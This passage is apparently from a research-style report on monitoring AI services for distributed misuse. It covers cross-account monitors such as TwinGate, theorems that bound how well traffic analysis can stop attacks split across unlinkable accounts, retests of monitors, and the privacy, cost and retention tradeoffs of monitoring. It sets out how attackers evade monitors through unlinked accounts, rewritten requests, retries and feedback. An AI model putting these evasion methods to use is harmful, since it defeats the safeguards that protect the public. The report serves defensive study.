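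The researchers also tested attackers who adapted to the defence. An automated attacker succeeded about 99% of the time without TwinGate and 9% with it. Rewriting every request raised the success rate to 16%, and an attacker with a full copy of the trained model reached 18%. These rates are lower than the 76% recall would suggest, partly because the attacker's failed attempts entered the memory and made later parts easier to recognise. More attempts did not noticeably help the attacker in this test.

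The harmless requests came mostly from general collections of questions, programming tasks and conversations, while the harmful goals came from safety tests. TwinGate may therefore have succeeded partly by learning which subjects are dangerous, and its false-positive rate could be much higher for harmless requests about those same subjects. Even at a rate of 0.2%, a server handling 1,700 harmless requests per second would wrongly block about 290,000 a day.

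Repeating earlier decisions could also cause errors when an attacker and an innocent user ask nearly the same question. The attacker would get an answer if TwinGate had already answered the innocent user, and the innocent user would be refused if TwinGate had already blocked the attacker. The researchers removed repeated requests from the test data, so the main results do not show how often either error would happen. Sun and colleagues later tested adapted versions of TwinGate and Brown and colleagues' monitor on traffic that included matched benign requests. Both stopped virtually no attacks within the permitted limits on false blocks.

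## 2026: what request traffic cannot show

Brown and colleagues' monitor and TwinGate are both designed to identify which requests in the traffic belong to one attack. In August 2026, Sun and colleagues showed that no analysis of the requests can prove an attack is under way if the attacker uses accounts that the service cannot connect and combines the answers elsewhere. How much protection is still possible depends largely on the innocent users who ask for the same help.

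### Grouped requests and pooled answers

Sun and colleagues use the term "linkable group" for a set of requests that a service can connect through an account, timing or other metadata. An access coalition is a person or team that can put all its answers in one place. The service can see the linkable groups, but the harm depends on the access coalitions, and the two may not match. An attacker with three unconnected accounts forms one coalition but three linkable groups. An office that shares a login is one linkable group, but it contains many coalitions if its staff never exchange answers.

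Suppose a harmful task needs the answers to three requests, A, B and C, and each request comes from a different new account. In one case, the same person controls all three accounts and combines the answers. In the other, the accounts belong to three strangers, each with an innocent use for one answer. The wording, order, timing and metadata of the requests are identical in both cases.

A monitor has the same information about A in both worlds, so it makes the same decision, provided any random choices it makes also come out the same. The history before B is then also the same, so it makes the same decision about B, and likewise about C. If it allows all three requests, an attack succeeds in the first world and nothing bad happens in the second. If it blocks one, it stops an attack in the first world but refuses an innocent person in the second. This is called the non-identification argument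 because the traffic is consistent with both worlds and so can't be used to determine which one is real.

Analysing the same traffic more thoroughly does not help, because draft answers, embeddings, suspicion scores, summaries and the model's internal activations all derive from the requests and so are the same in both worlds. Reading the draft answer, as monitors such as TurnGate do, shows what the answer would enable but not who will combine it with other answers.

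However, the two worlds need not be equally likely. If three accounts opened within a minute and asked for three unusual, complementary pieces of code, one attacker might be a far better explanation than three strangers, and a provider could reasonably act on that. The non-identification argument shows only that the provider can't be certain, so it can still make good guesses. Sun and colleagues had to make stronger assumptions to put a number on the best possible defence.

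### The limit for a single attempt

Suppose ten accounts ask for A, ten for B and ten for C, and any three of them could belong to the attacker. To guarantee that nobody collects all three answers, the service has to refuse all ten requests of one kind, a third of the total. If it answers even one request of each kind, those three could be the attacker's.

A provider that accepts some successful attacks can block fewer requests. The one-attempt theorem gives the best result that any defender can achieve:

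lowest attack success = max(0, 1 − B ÷ D).

B is the average number of matched benign requests that the defender blocks during one attack campaign. D is the number it would have to block to stop every task. D equals the sum, across all tasks, of the number of matched benign requests for the required operation that has the fewest in each task.

Suppose one task needs three operations that 10, 25 and 40 innocent users also request, and another needs two operations that 15 and 30 innocent users also request. The smallest numbers for the two tasks are 10 and 15, so D, their sum, is 25. If the provider is willing to block five innocent requests on average, attack success cannot fall below 1 − 5/25, or 80%.

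The proof first shows that no defender can do better. For the operation with ten matched benign requests and one attack request, if all 11 look equally likely to be the attacker's, a defender that blocks the attack request 20% of the time will also block an average of two benign ones. Withholding one operation is enough to stop a task, and the defender blocks the fewest benign requests by withholding the one that the fewest innocent people want. Adding up these minimums over all the tasks gives the formula.

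The second half of the proof describes a policy that reaches the limit by making one random choice for the whole campaign. With probability 20%, it blocks every request for the operation that innocent users request least in each task, and otherwise it blocks nothing. This stops both tasks 20% of the time and blocks 25 × 20% = 5 innocent requests on average. Making a single choice for all the tasks matters if the attacker needs to complete only one of them. Two independent choices, each with a 50% chance of blocking, would stop both tasks only 25% of the time, compared with 50% for a shared choice.

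The theorem assumes a defender with every advantage that traffic can offer: the complete history, unlimited computing power, and exact knowledge of which requests the service can link and, if useful, of the operation each request would supply. A real monitor has less information, so it cannot do better under the same conditions.

The other assumptions are more restrictive:

- The attacker plans every request in advance and makes one attempt at each operation.
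- The listed operations are the only way to complete the task.
- No request is useful for more than one task.
- Nothing visible makes an attack request more or less likely to be the attacker's than a matched benign request for the same operation.

The result depends heavily on the last condition, which Sun and colleagues call role exchangeability. It depends less on the third condition. In their data, letting tasks share 80% of their operations reduced the burden of stopping every task by about a quarter.

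That data includes 91 tasks with 365 operations, and 11,393 matched benign requests. D is 1,998, so stopping every task means blocking 17.5% of the matched benign requests. If a provider can block only 1% of them, or about 114 requests, the formula gives a minimum attack success of 94.3%. A provider that wanted to stop as many tasks as possible, without protecting against them all equally, could start with the tasks that require blocking the fewest benign requests. Stopping a quarter of the tasks would mean blocking 2.2% of the matched benign requests.

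Stopping an attack blocks fewer benign requests when the attack needs an unusual operation. Suppose a task has four operations, three with 1,000 matched benign requests each and one with 10. Withholding the rare operation stops the task and blocks only 10 of the 3,010 benign requests, or 0.3%. If nobody else wants the operation, withholding it blocks no benign requests.

### When innocent users are recognisable

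The 17.5% figure assumes that every innocent user, like the attacker, appears as a new group with no history. At the other extreme, all the innocent requests for an operation might come from one established group, such as a company whose staff use the same business account every day.

The defender can then pick one operation in each task and refuse the first request for it from any group it has not seen before. The company loses one request per task, and an attacker with a new identity and a single attempt gets nothing. With one refusal for each of the 91 tasks, the defender refuses about 0.8% of the 11,393 matched benign requests. The tasks, the requests and the defender's knowledge are unchanged, so the difference between 0.8% and 17.5% comes entirely from how innocent users are grouped.

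Sun and colleagues also tried 800 random groupings between these extremes. When the defender used the same rule and blocked 1% of matched benign requests, attack success had a median of 80% and fell between 36% and 91% for nine-tenths of the groupings. A provider would therefore have to know a lot about its users to predict how well the rule would work. The rule is also more likely to block honest new customers, because they look just like the attacker.

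### What happens when users try again

A second theorem allows each user to retry a blocked request. Under similar assumptions,

lowest attack success = max(0, 1 − β ÷ (d × [R − (R − 1)β])).

R is the maximum number of attempts at each operation. β is the share of benign requests that the defender blocks, counting retries. d, the equivalent of D as a proportion, is the share of innocent users whom the defender would have to turn away to stop every task.

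Suppose d is 0.0506 and the provider blocks at most 1% of benign requests. With one attempt, the expression in square brackets equals 1, and the lowest attack success is 1 − 0.01/0.0506, or 80.2%. With 16 attempts, it equals 16 − 15 × 0.01 = 15.85. Multiplying by d gives 0.802, so the lowest attack success is 1 − 0.01/0.802, or 98.75%. These figures match the medians for the 800 groupings. In the grouping most favourable to the defender, every one-attempt attack can be stopped within the 1% limit, but attack success rises to 37% with two attempts and 92% with 16.

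Much of this increase comes from how the formula counts harm to honest users. The theorem's best policy blocks every attempt at the chosen operation, so retrying does not get the attacker past it. But honest users it refuses also retry, and each may now add 16 refusals to the total instead of one. To stay below 1%, the provider has to use the policy less often.

If the provider counts each honest user once, and only if all their attempts fail, the formula becomes max(0, 1 − f/d), where f is the share of honest users who never get an answer. With f at 1%, attack success is 80.2% however many attempts each user makes. The 1% limit on refused requests is much stricter than it sounds, because with 16 attempts it means that only about 0.06% of honest users get nothing.

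Retries do more damage to monitors that judge each attempt separately. If every operation an attack requires has a fixed chance of getting through and attempts are independent, an attacker who retries enough will almost certainly succeed. An attack that requires four operations, each with a 20% chance, succeeds 0.16% of the time with one attempt per operation and 89% of the time with 16.

An attacker also learns which requests get through, but the provider does not learn whether a refusal stopped an attack or inconvenienced an innocent person. In simulations, the attacker's feedback raised median attack success from 47.2% to 99.4%.

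### Retesting existing monitors

Sun and colleagues tested how real monitors compare with these limits, using tasks built from synthetic cybersecurity programming exercises that they ran only in an isolated test environment. Language models rewrote the attack requests to fit innocent settings, such as a different kind of organisation. A rewritten request counted as a matched benign request only if the model's answer passed the same automatic tests as the answer to the original. Innocent users therefore received help that would have served the attacker just as well. Ordinary chat messages provided unrelated background traffic.

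In each of 64 rounds, the researchers assigned one request for each operation to the attacker and the rest to innocent users. The text, order and accounts stayed the same, but the assignments changed between rounds so that each request was the attacker's about equally often. This prevented a monitor from succeeding just by recognising the style of the attack requests.

The researchers tested ten policies, including no defence. They adapted the policies that came from published monitors to use the same information as the others. They chose each threshold on separate tasks, aiming to block at most 1% of matched benign requests and 0.5% of the background traffic. The table shows the results for the 21 tasks in the main test, with one attempt per operation.

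| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matched benign requests blocked | Within both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Classifier based on words and letter patterns | 94.6% | 1.3% | No |
| Granite Guardian, a pointwise screen | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Clustering monitor, after Brown and colleagues | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Sequential monitor with a running summary, after Yueh-Han Chen's team | 97.6% | 0.6% | Yes |
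| Judge that also reads descriptions of harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | No |
| Ledger with a separate judge, after Yang and colleagues | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Matching requests to a list of known operations | 93.9% | 1.4% | No |
| Exact knowledge of what every request supplies | 0% | 22.3% | No |

The best monitor within the limits still let 97.6% of attacks through. The policy in the last row, which no real provider could use, is given the exact operation each request supplies and keeps one record for all users. It stopped every attack, but only by blocking 22.3% of the matched benign requests, because its record does not show whether the earlier answers went to different people. With a separate record for each linkable group, it blocked no benign requests but also stopped no attacks from unconnected accounts.

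The researchers compared these policies with a control that is given a record of which answers end up together. It refuses a request only if the answer would complete a harmful set for the same coalition, so by design it stops every attack and refuses no innocent users. The control and the policy in the last row both have exact information about what each request supplies, but only the control has information about who combines the answers. That additional information reduces the share of innocent users refused from 22.3% to zero.

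Deciding in real time also means blocking more benign requests. On one set of requests, the policy with exact knowledge of operations blocked 22.4% of matched benign requests as they arrived. The best policy with all the traffic available in advance would have needed to block only 17.1%.

Five of the eight monitors identified what kind of help a request was for, separating requests for the tasks' operations from background traffic with an AUC between 0.97 and 0.99. The monitors could not distinguish attackers from innocent users who wanted the same operation. Across 1,381 threshold settings on a second set of tasks, the median setting blocked attack requests only 1.03 times as often as matched benign ones. However, rotating the attacker's part almost guarantees a ratio near 1, so this result is more a check on the experiment than independent evidence about real attackers.

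The second set had 23 tasks of kinds that the researchers had not used to train or tune the monitors. Every monitor that stayed within the limits let through at least 99% of attacks. The sequential monitor let through only 2.5%, but it exceeded the limits by blocking 65% of the matched benign requests. Even when the researchers set the thresholds using these tasks, the best of the monitors they could retune let through 96.3% of attacks when it blocked 1% of matched benign requests, and 60.3% when it blocked 10%.

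The monitors did better when fewer innocent users wanted the same help. With one matched benign request for each attack request, the sequential monitor reduced attack success to 40% on the first attempt. With about 12 benign requests for each attack request, no monitor within the limits reduced attack success below 99%, and every attack succeeded on the second attempt.

### How far the result applies

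The retest did not fairly test each monitor at its best. To save money, Sun and colleagues ran the four monitors that use a language-model judge on a small, 2-billion-parameter model. These judges read only the first 400 characters of each request. The matched benign requests had a median length of 6,362 characters and opened with background text, so in 2,488 of 2,491 cases the text the judge read ended before the actual request. The adapted TwinGate read only the first 64 tokens, less than 5% of a typical request.

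The researchers found these problems and ran further checks. With a longer input and the common opening text removed, TwinGate still blocked nothing within the limits. Removing that text also left every monitor close to chance at distinguishing the original attack requests from matched benign ones, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.54. However, the judges' results in the table appear to come from the shortened inputs, so they are weak evidence of how well Brown and colleagues' monitor could perform with the stronger judge it originally used. This weakness doesn't affect the theorems or the policy with exact knowledge.

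A larger uncertainty is whether real attackers are as hard to distinguish from innocent users as the theorems assume. The experiment makes roles exchangeable by rotating the attacker's part, so it cannot test whether they are exchangeable on a real service. Attackers may reuse software, work at unusual hours or phrase requests in ways that innocent users do not. Any such difference could make them easier to stop.

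The number of innocent users per operation is also artificial. It depends on how many acceptable rewrites the language models produced, and the 91 tasks are those for which every operation had at least ten. Real demand may vary much more between operations, and if even one operation in a task were rare, stopping that task would affect far fewer innocent users. Public records of AI traffic also don't show which users share answers or which accounts a company can reliably link, so nobody outside the companies can say whether the true figure is closer to 0.8% or 17.5%.

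The tasks cover only one field, and their parts are pieces of code with precise tests. Scattered advice about chemistry or fraud may be harder to combine, or easier to obtain elsewhere. Even in this field, only 262 of the 491 tasks the researchers screened could be completed from separate answers with no monitor in place.

The 1% limit on matched benign requests is also a choice. In one simulated mix of traffic, these requests made up 0.061% of all benign requests. The policy with exact knowledge could stop every attack in that mix by blocking about a quarter of the matched benign requests, or roughly one in 6,500 of all benign requests. That overall false-positive rate is low, but the refusals would fall on a small group of people with a legitimate need for the help, such as security engineers. A real monitor would also make more mistakes.

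### Why earlier monitors did better

These results don't contradict the success of other monitors under different conditions. A monitor that covers a whole conversation or account can catch an attacker who asks for everything there, because it can link the requests whose answers the attacker combines. Anthropic could also link the accounts in the distillation campaigns, using evidence outside the text.

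The original tests of the cross-account monitors used ordinary background traffic, so they measured whether a monitor could find attacks that differed from most requests. Tests with matched benign requests measure whether it can tell an attacker from an innocent person with the same needs. A monitor that passes the first kind of test can still fail this one. Brown and colleagues say their monitor does not solve distributed misuse.

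A theoretical argument in the *TwinGate* paper has the same gap. Sun and colleagues argued that an attacker would eventually run out of ways to evade the monitor. To avoid detection, each new part of an attack has to be far enough from the earlier parts in the trained embedding space, but it also has to serve the same goal, and only a limited number of parts can meet both conditions. The argument leaves out innocent users whose requests fall in the same region. A stricter threshold restricts the attacker more but also blocks more of those users, and the August theorems quantify that tradeoff.

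Anyone who claims that a stateful monitor works should therefore test it with matched benign requests. Otherwise, attacks may succeed less often only because the monitor refuses everyone who asks for a certain kind of help. Sun and colleagues also recommend reporting how the monitor groups requests, why those groups should correspond to people who share answers, what happens after a refusal, and how much money or effort it takes to get a new identity or try again.

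### Evidence that escapes the limit

The theorems apply to information that is in the traffic or can be computed from it. A provider can avoid their limits by learning about its users from other sources, by making it harder to create new identities and retry requests, or by controlling what users can do with the answers.

Reliable identification lets a monitor link several accounts to one person. Anthropic, for example, has an identity check that requires a government ID and a selfie, which an outside company called Persona collects and holds. Such checks reduce users' privacy, and they do not show whether two verified people are sharing answers.

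With authorisation, the question is whether the user has permission to do the work, rather than what the requests add up to. OpenAI runs the Daybreak programme for cybersecurity specialists. Its Blue tier reduces refusals on some models for verified defensive work in authorised environments. The Red tier requires separate approval and stronger verification, and gives access to specialised cyber models for work such as authorised penetration testing, in which experts attack a client's systems to find weaknesses. OpenAI says approval depends on factors such as identity checks, risk and intended use.

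The Axios article *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been running into high refusal rates as AI companies tried to help them without also helping hackers. Many of these defenders' requests are matched benign requests. Authorisation lets the company answer a verified defender and refuse a stranger who sends identical text. The theorems assume that the company has no grounds for treating the two differently. Innocent users without approval still face refusals, and anyone who steals an approved account gains its privileges.

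Payment requirements, reputation systems and rate limits can make new identities or repeated attempts expensive. Suppose a task needs four operations, every attempt requires a new account and each account costs $50. Trying each operation once costs $200, and trying each 16 times costs $3,200. The higher cost might deter a petty criminal but probably not a government.

Controlling outputs can prevent users from combining answers even if the provider never finds out who they are. A provider could run the code that a model writes in a closed environment and return only approved results, or restrict an AI agent to systems that the customer has permission to use. These controls are practical for some agents that work on the provider's own servers, but much less useful for written answers, which anyone can copy.

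## What aggregate monitoring costs in errors, delay, money and privacy

In one test, the cross-account monitor that Brown and colleagues built refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. At that rate, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would produce 14,700 false alarms daily. If staff spent five minutes on each, the review would take 1,225 hours, which is a day's work for more than 150 people. Because attacks are rare, these reviewers would spend nearly all their time on innocent users. To reduce the work, the company could raise the threshold for flagging and miss more attacks, or act on flags automatically and leave innocent users to deal with the mistakes.

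### False alarms and appeals

The consequences for a wrongly flagged user vary widely. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* describes a mild case: Anthropic's safeguards redirect a question about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry from its Fable 5 model to another model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Google's *Abuse monitoring*, a policy for developers who use its Gemini models, allows more serious steps. Google may ask the developer about the work by email, limit or suspend access, or, for serious violations, permanently close access to Gemini and other Google services. Any notice of a suspension or closure includes a link to appeal.

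A flag can also keep a conversation in storage for much longer. When Anthropic's automated systems flag a consumer chat as a violation, the company keeps the chat for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. Its terms for business products set the same limits.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns in business customers' traffic without showing the text to OpenAI's staff. A customer who disagrees with an alert can check it against their own records and choose what to send OpenAI in an appeal. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted at the time that OpenAI had given few details about how it would handle false positives.

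Refusals are harder to appeal when a monitor judges many accounts together, because the user can't simply explain a single message. A user whose request was grouped into a suspicious cluster may have done nothing unusual, and the company can't show them the evidence against them because it is in other people's conversations.

### The price of reading related conversations

Suppose the million conversations average 3,000 tokens each. Forrester gives the June 2026 price of Fable 5 as $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output. At that input price, the reading would cost:

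| What the model reads | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every conversation once | 3 billion | $30,000 |
| 20 related conversations for every conversation | 60 billion | $600,000 |
| 20 related conversations for 1% of conversations | 0.6 billion | $6,000 |

If each conversation has 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and customers also used Fable 5, they would have paid $70,000 for the million conversations. Reading 20 related conversations for each one would cost more than eight times as much. Reading every conversation once and giving only the most suspicious 1% the longer review would cost $36,000, about half of what customers paid.

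A provider could spend much less, because its running costs are presumably below its list prices and a smaller model could do the first reading. Anthropic's estimate implies that Clio would process the million conversations for about $490, although it only sorts them. The cost of human review is harder to cut. At an assumed wage of $40 an hour, checking the 14,700 false alarms would cost $49,000, more than the $36,000 that the reading would cost at Fable 5's prices.

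Storage costs little by comparison. At about four characters per token, the million conversations take up roughly 12 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Customers of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's monitoring service for businesses, can keep the records in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the service is free, but the cloud provider charges the customer for storing, reading, writing and transferring the data.

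### Blocking an answer or reviewing it later

Blocking matters most when a single answer or action could complete the harm. A provider cannot take back a working program for breaking into a computer once an attacker has it, and an agent may not be able to reverse a payment or recover deleted files. These decisions have to be automatic because few customers would wait a week for a person to check a request. Brown and colleagues' monitor added little delay to about 99% of requests, while 20 people working eight hours a day would need almost eight days to check 14,700 flags.

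Reviewing conversations later can still limit harms that depend on continued help. The operators in the job fraud needed a model throughout their employment, and the laboratories accused of copying Claude wanted millions of answers, so even a late ban could deny them much of that help. Late discovery also lets a provider warn victims or tell the owner of a stolen access key to cancel it. A provider can combine the two approaches by having software pause an agent before an irreversible action and asking a person to check only the paused sessions.

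Later review is also possible only if the records still exist. If a company deletes ordinary conversations after 30 days and an attacker sends one part of a task every five weeks, the company never has two parts on record at once, unless the monitor flagged an earlier part or kept some trace of it.

### What the companies keep

The table gives retention periods from Anthropic's *Covered Models* and from OpenAI's and Google's developer documentation. An API is the interface through which other companies' software uses a model.

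| Service | What the company may keep to look for abuse | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models | Prompts and answers | At least 30 days |
| OpenAI's API | Prompts, answers and classifier results | Up to 30 days |
| Google's Gemini API | Prompts, added context and answers | 55 days |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Prompts that classifiers find suspicious | Up to 90 days |
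| Google Cloud, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Prompts and answers | Up to 30 days |
| Google Cloud, Fable, Mythos and several GPT models | Prompts and answers | Up to 30 days |

All three companies make exceptions. Anthropic keeps records longer during a safety investigation or when the law requires it. OpenAI does so when the law requires it or when the company reasonably needs the records to protect its services or other people from harm. Google does not log flagged prompts by default for customers with a negotiated contract called a Cloud Master Agreement. For those customers, the logs from Gemini 4 Argon stay in their own environment, and Google's staff do not review them.

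Some business customers have contracts for zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request. OpenAI offers these contracts to customers it approves. Until it introduced Private Safety Processing, the contracts limited its safety systems to judging each of these customers' interactions separately.

Even these contracts let OpenAI keep some content. It keeps images that it suspects show child sexual abuse for staff to review, because US law requires it to report such material. It can also notify a customer in writing that a particular model is no longer available with zero retention, and then store that customer's content in encrypted logs that staff cannot review unless the law requires it. If OpenAI reasonably needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it can instead keep content that its classifiers flag and have staff read it.

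### The dispute over keeping records

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its Fable and Mythos models, even for business customers who had zero-retention contracts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. A monitor that discards each prompt after judging it cannot compare that prompt with later ones.

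OpenAI agrees that a monitor needs this wider view. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, gives an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Together, the two conversations might reveal preparations for a cyberattack.

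Many business customers objected to Anthropic's rule. Banks, law firms and healthcare companies told Anthropic that strict rules govern who may see some of their material, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports. If another company held their data, they would also have to notify their own customers and update contracts. In a risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow.

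The privacy case against retention also applies to people who have no contract to negotiate. A thief can steal stored conversations, and a court can demand them, until the company deletes them. Linking conversations to find hidden attacks increases the risk, as linking records does in a statistical database, because it can also reveal innocent people's secrets. For example, a question about a medicine, another about employment law and a third about a particular town could together identify a patient who is in dispute with an employer.

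To limit this risk, Anthropic by default prevents its staff from reading conversations retained under the June rule. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and the system records every access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. These measures protect against curious employees, but users still have to trust the company to run the system as it describes.

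By September, Anthropic had turned to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards after customers pushed back, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). The headline overstates the change, because 30-day retention was still the default in November, including for the newer Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Eligible business customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for a limited time while they move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

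Anthropic's and OpenAI's new systems let customers keep the text on infrastructure they control while automated software searches it for patterns. Anthropic's system sends its flags to the customer, while OpenAI's also sends OpenAI an alert that gives only the type of activity and its severity. OpenAI is developing a version that stores the text on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

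CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia as saying that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. He considers OpenAI's design feasible but hard for outsiders to verify, and says zero retention moves the work of preserving evidence from the provider to the customer.

If the attacker is the customer, rather than a dishonest employee or someone using stolen credentials, flags sent only to the customer reach only the attacker. Separate stores may also make it harder to link evidence between customers. If two companies' systems each raise a mild alert about half of the same attack, OpenAI learns the category and severity of both alerts but cannot compare the text.

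Technical safeguards might reduce the need for trust. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali considers combining encryption with remote attestation, in which a computer proves to an outsider which software it is running. A customer could then check that only the approved monitor had read the data. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges.

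People on consumer plans have less choice. OpenAI's zero-retention controls do not cover ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans, and Anthropic's June rule changed nothing for its consumer plans because the company already kept those conversations.

Data-protection law limits how long companies can keep personal data but doesn't set a standard number of days. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data, to collect no more than they need for a stated purpose, and to keep it no longer than that purpose requires. Security can be a valid purpose, but a company still has to justify keeping data for 55 days instead of 30. The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, which could include closing an account that someone needs for work.

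HIPAA, the US health privacy law, does not rule out retention either. OpenAI lets customers with a suitable healthcare agreement process patient data under its encrypted-log arrangement, which retains the data. Apeksha Kaushik, a Gartner analyst quoted by CBINEWS, says zero-retention designs may help companies comply with the GDPR and HIPAA, depending on how they are implemented and on regulators' guidance.

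### Identity checks and trusted access

AI companies check identities, run access programmes such as OpenAI's Daybreak, and restrict who can use some of their most capable models. Anthropic offers Mythos only to approved partners. According to Forrester, in June these were the US government, approved biology researchers and members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding flaws in important software.

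Access can also come with closer monitoring. When Google Cloud customers use certain Claude models through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, Google logs all their prompts and answers for up to 30 days. This rule does not apply to the same models outside the programme. Someone with authority to bind the organisation must also accept the terms for each project. The provider can therefore link the requests to a named organisation and has a record of its sensitive work.

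Verification can also reduce the number of innocent people a provider has to refuse. Suppose ten innocent users ask for code that an attack also needs, and eight of them are verified. The provider can answer those eight and refuse everyone else, which turns away two innocent users instead of ten. But this fails if the attacker obtains a verified account, and Anthropic says some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen business credentials.

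Independent researchers, students, newcomers and people without the right documents are likely to lose out. Small organisations may also struggle to get approval. Meserole (2026) told a congressional subcommittee in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* that AI-assisted attacks are likely to hit small and under-resourced water, energy, healthcare and local government operators especially hard. These operators could benefit greatly from a capable defensive model but may not have the staff to apply for one.

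### Attacks spread over several companies

Suppose a harmful task needs answers A, B and C. An attacker gets A and B from one company and C from another. Even a perfect monitor at either company, with every account correctly linked, could find only part of the attack. To detect the whole attack, the companies would have to combine their records and recognise that the requests came from the same person.

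The main channel for sharing such information is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement that the members signed in March 2025. Under the agreement, they may share information about weaknesses in models, threats (including suspected attackers and technical signs of an attack) and dangerous capabilities. They may use what they receive only for safety and security, which includes improving their monitors.

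According to *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, Frontier Model Forum members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and information about security flaws. They have also used their information-sharing agreement to develop test data on prompts with both harmless and harmful uses. The Forum plans to try sharing information with AI companies outside its membership.

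The agreement is most useful once a company suspects something. In the example, neither company has a reason to report an ordinary-looking request for A or C, and sharing everyone's ordinary requests would intrude on privacy far more than sharing a known attacker's network address. Under some contracts, the provider also has no text to share. Shared lists of suspects could also spread mistakes, if several companies ban someone because of one company's false alarm.

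Companies can more easily share information about model copying, because it involves many accounts and they have a common interest in stopping it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies exchange information about it through the Forum. OpenAI confirmed its participation, while Google and Anthropic declined to comment. In September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs said that the company's wider safety work with Google DeepMind and Anthropic had been under way for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

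Competition law limits this cooperation because the companies are rivals. In 2014, US agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that this statement covered signs of attack and defensive measures, not commercially sensitive information about prices, customers or plans. A malicious network address is clearly a sign of attack, but sharing customers' conversations would be riskier because they could reveal who a company's customers are and how they use its product.

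Companies lack more general guidance on collaborating with competitors. US agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 and had not replaced them after a public consultation closed in May 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, asked for clearer advice on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. Schnabel and Crane (2026) argue in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* that a proposed bill would help keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security.

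Antitrust officials have been sceptical of a special exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that combining one with regulation "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect established companies from competition. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. The question was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether existing law was enough.

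Even full cooperation between companies would not cover models that people run on their own computers, where no provider sees the requests. Meserole warns that a copy made by training on a model's answers can gain the model's abilities without its safeguards, and that attackers can use the copy without interference once someone releases it openly. Openly available models can already do some of the work that companies monitor for. In Brown and colleagues' tests, GLM-5, which anyone can download, did as well alone as it did with the guarded model, so a monitor on the guarded model would have had nothing to detect if an attacker had used only GLM-5.
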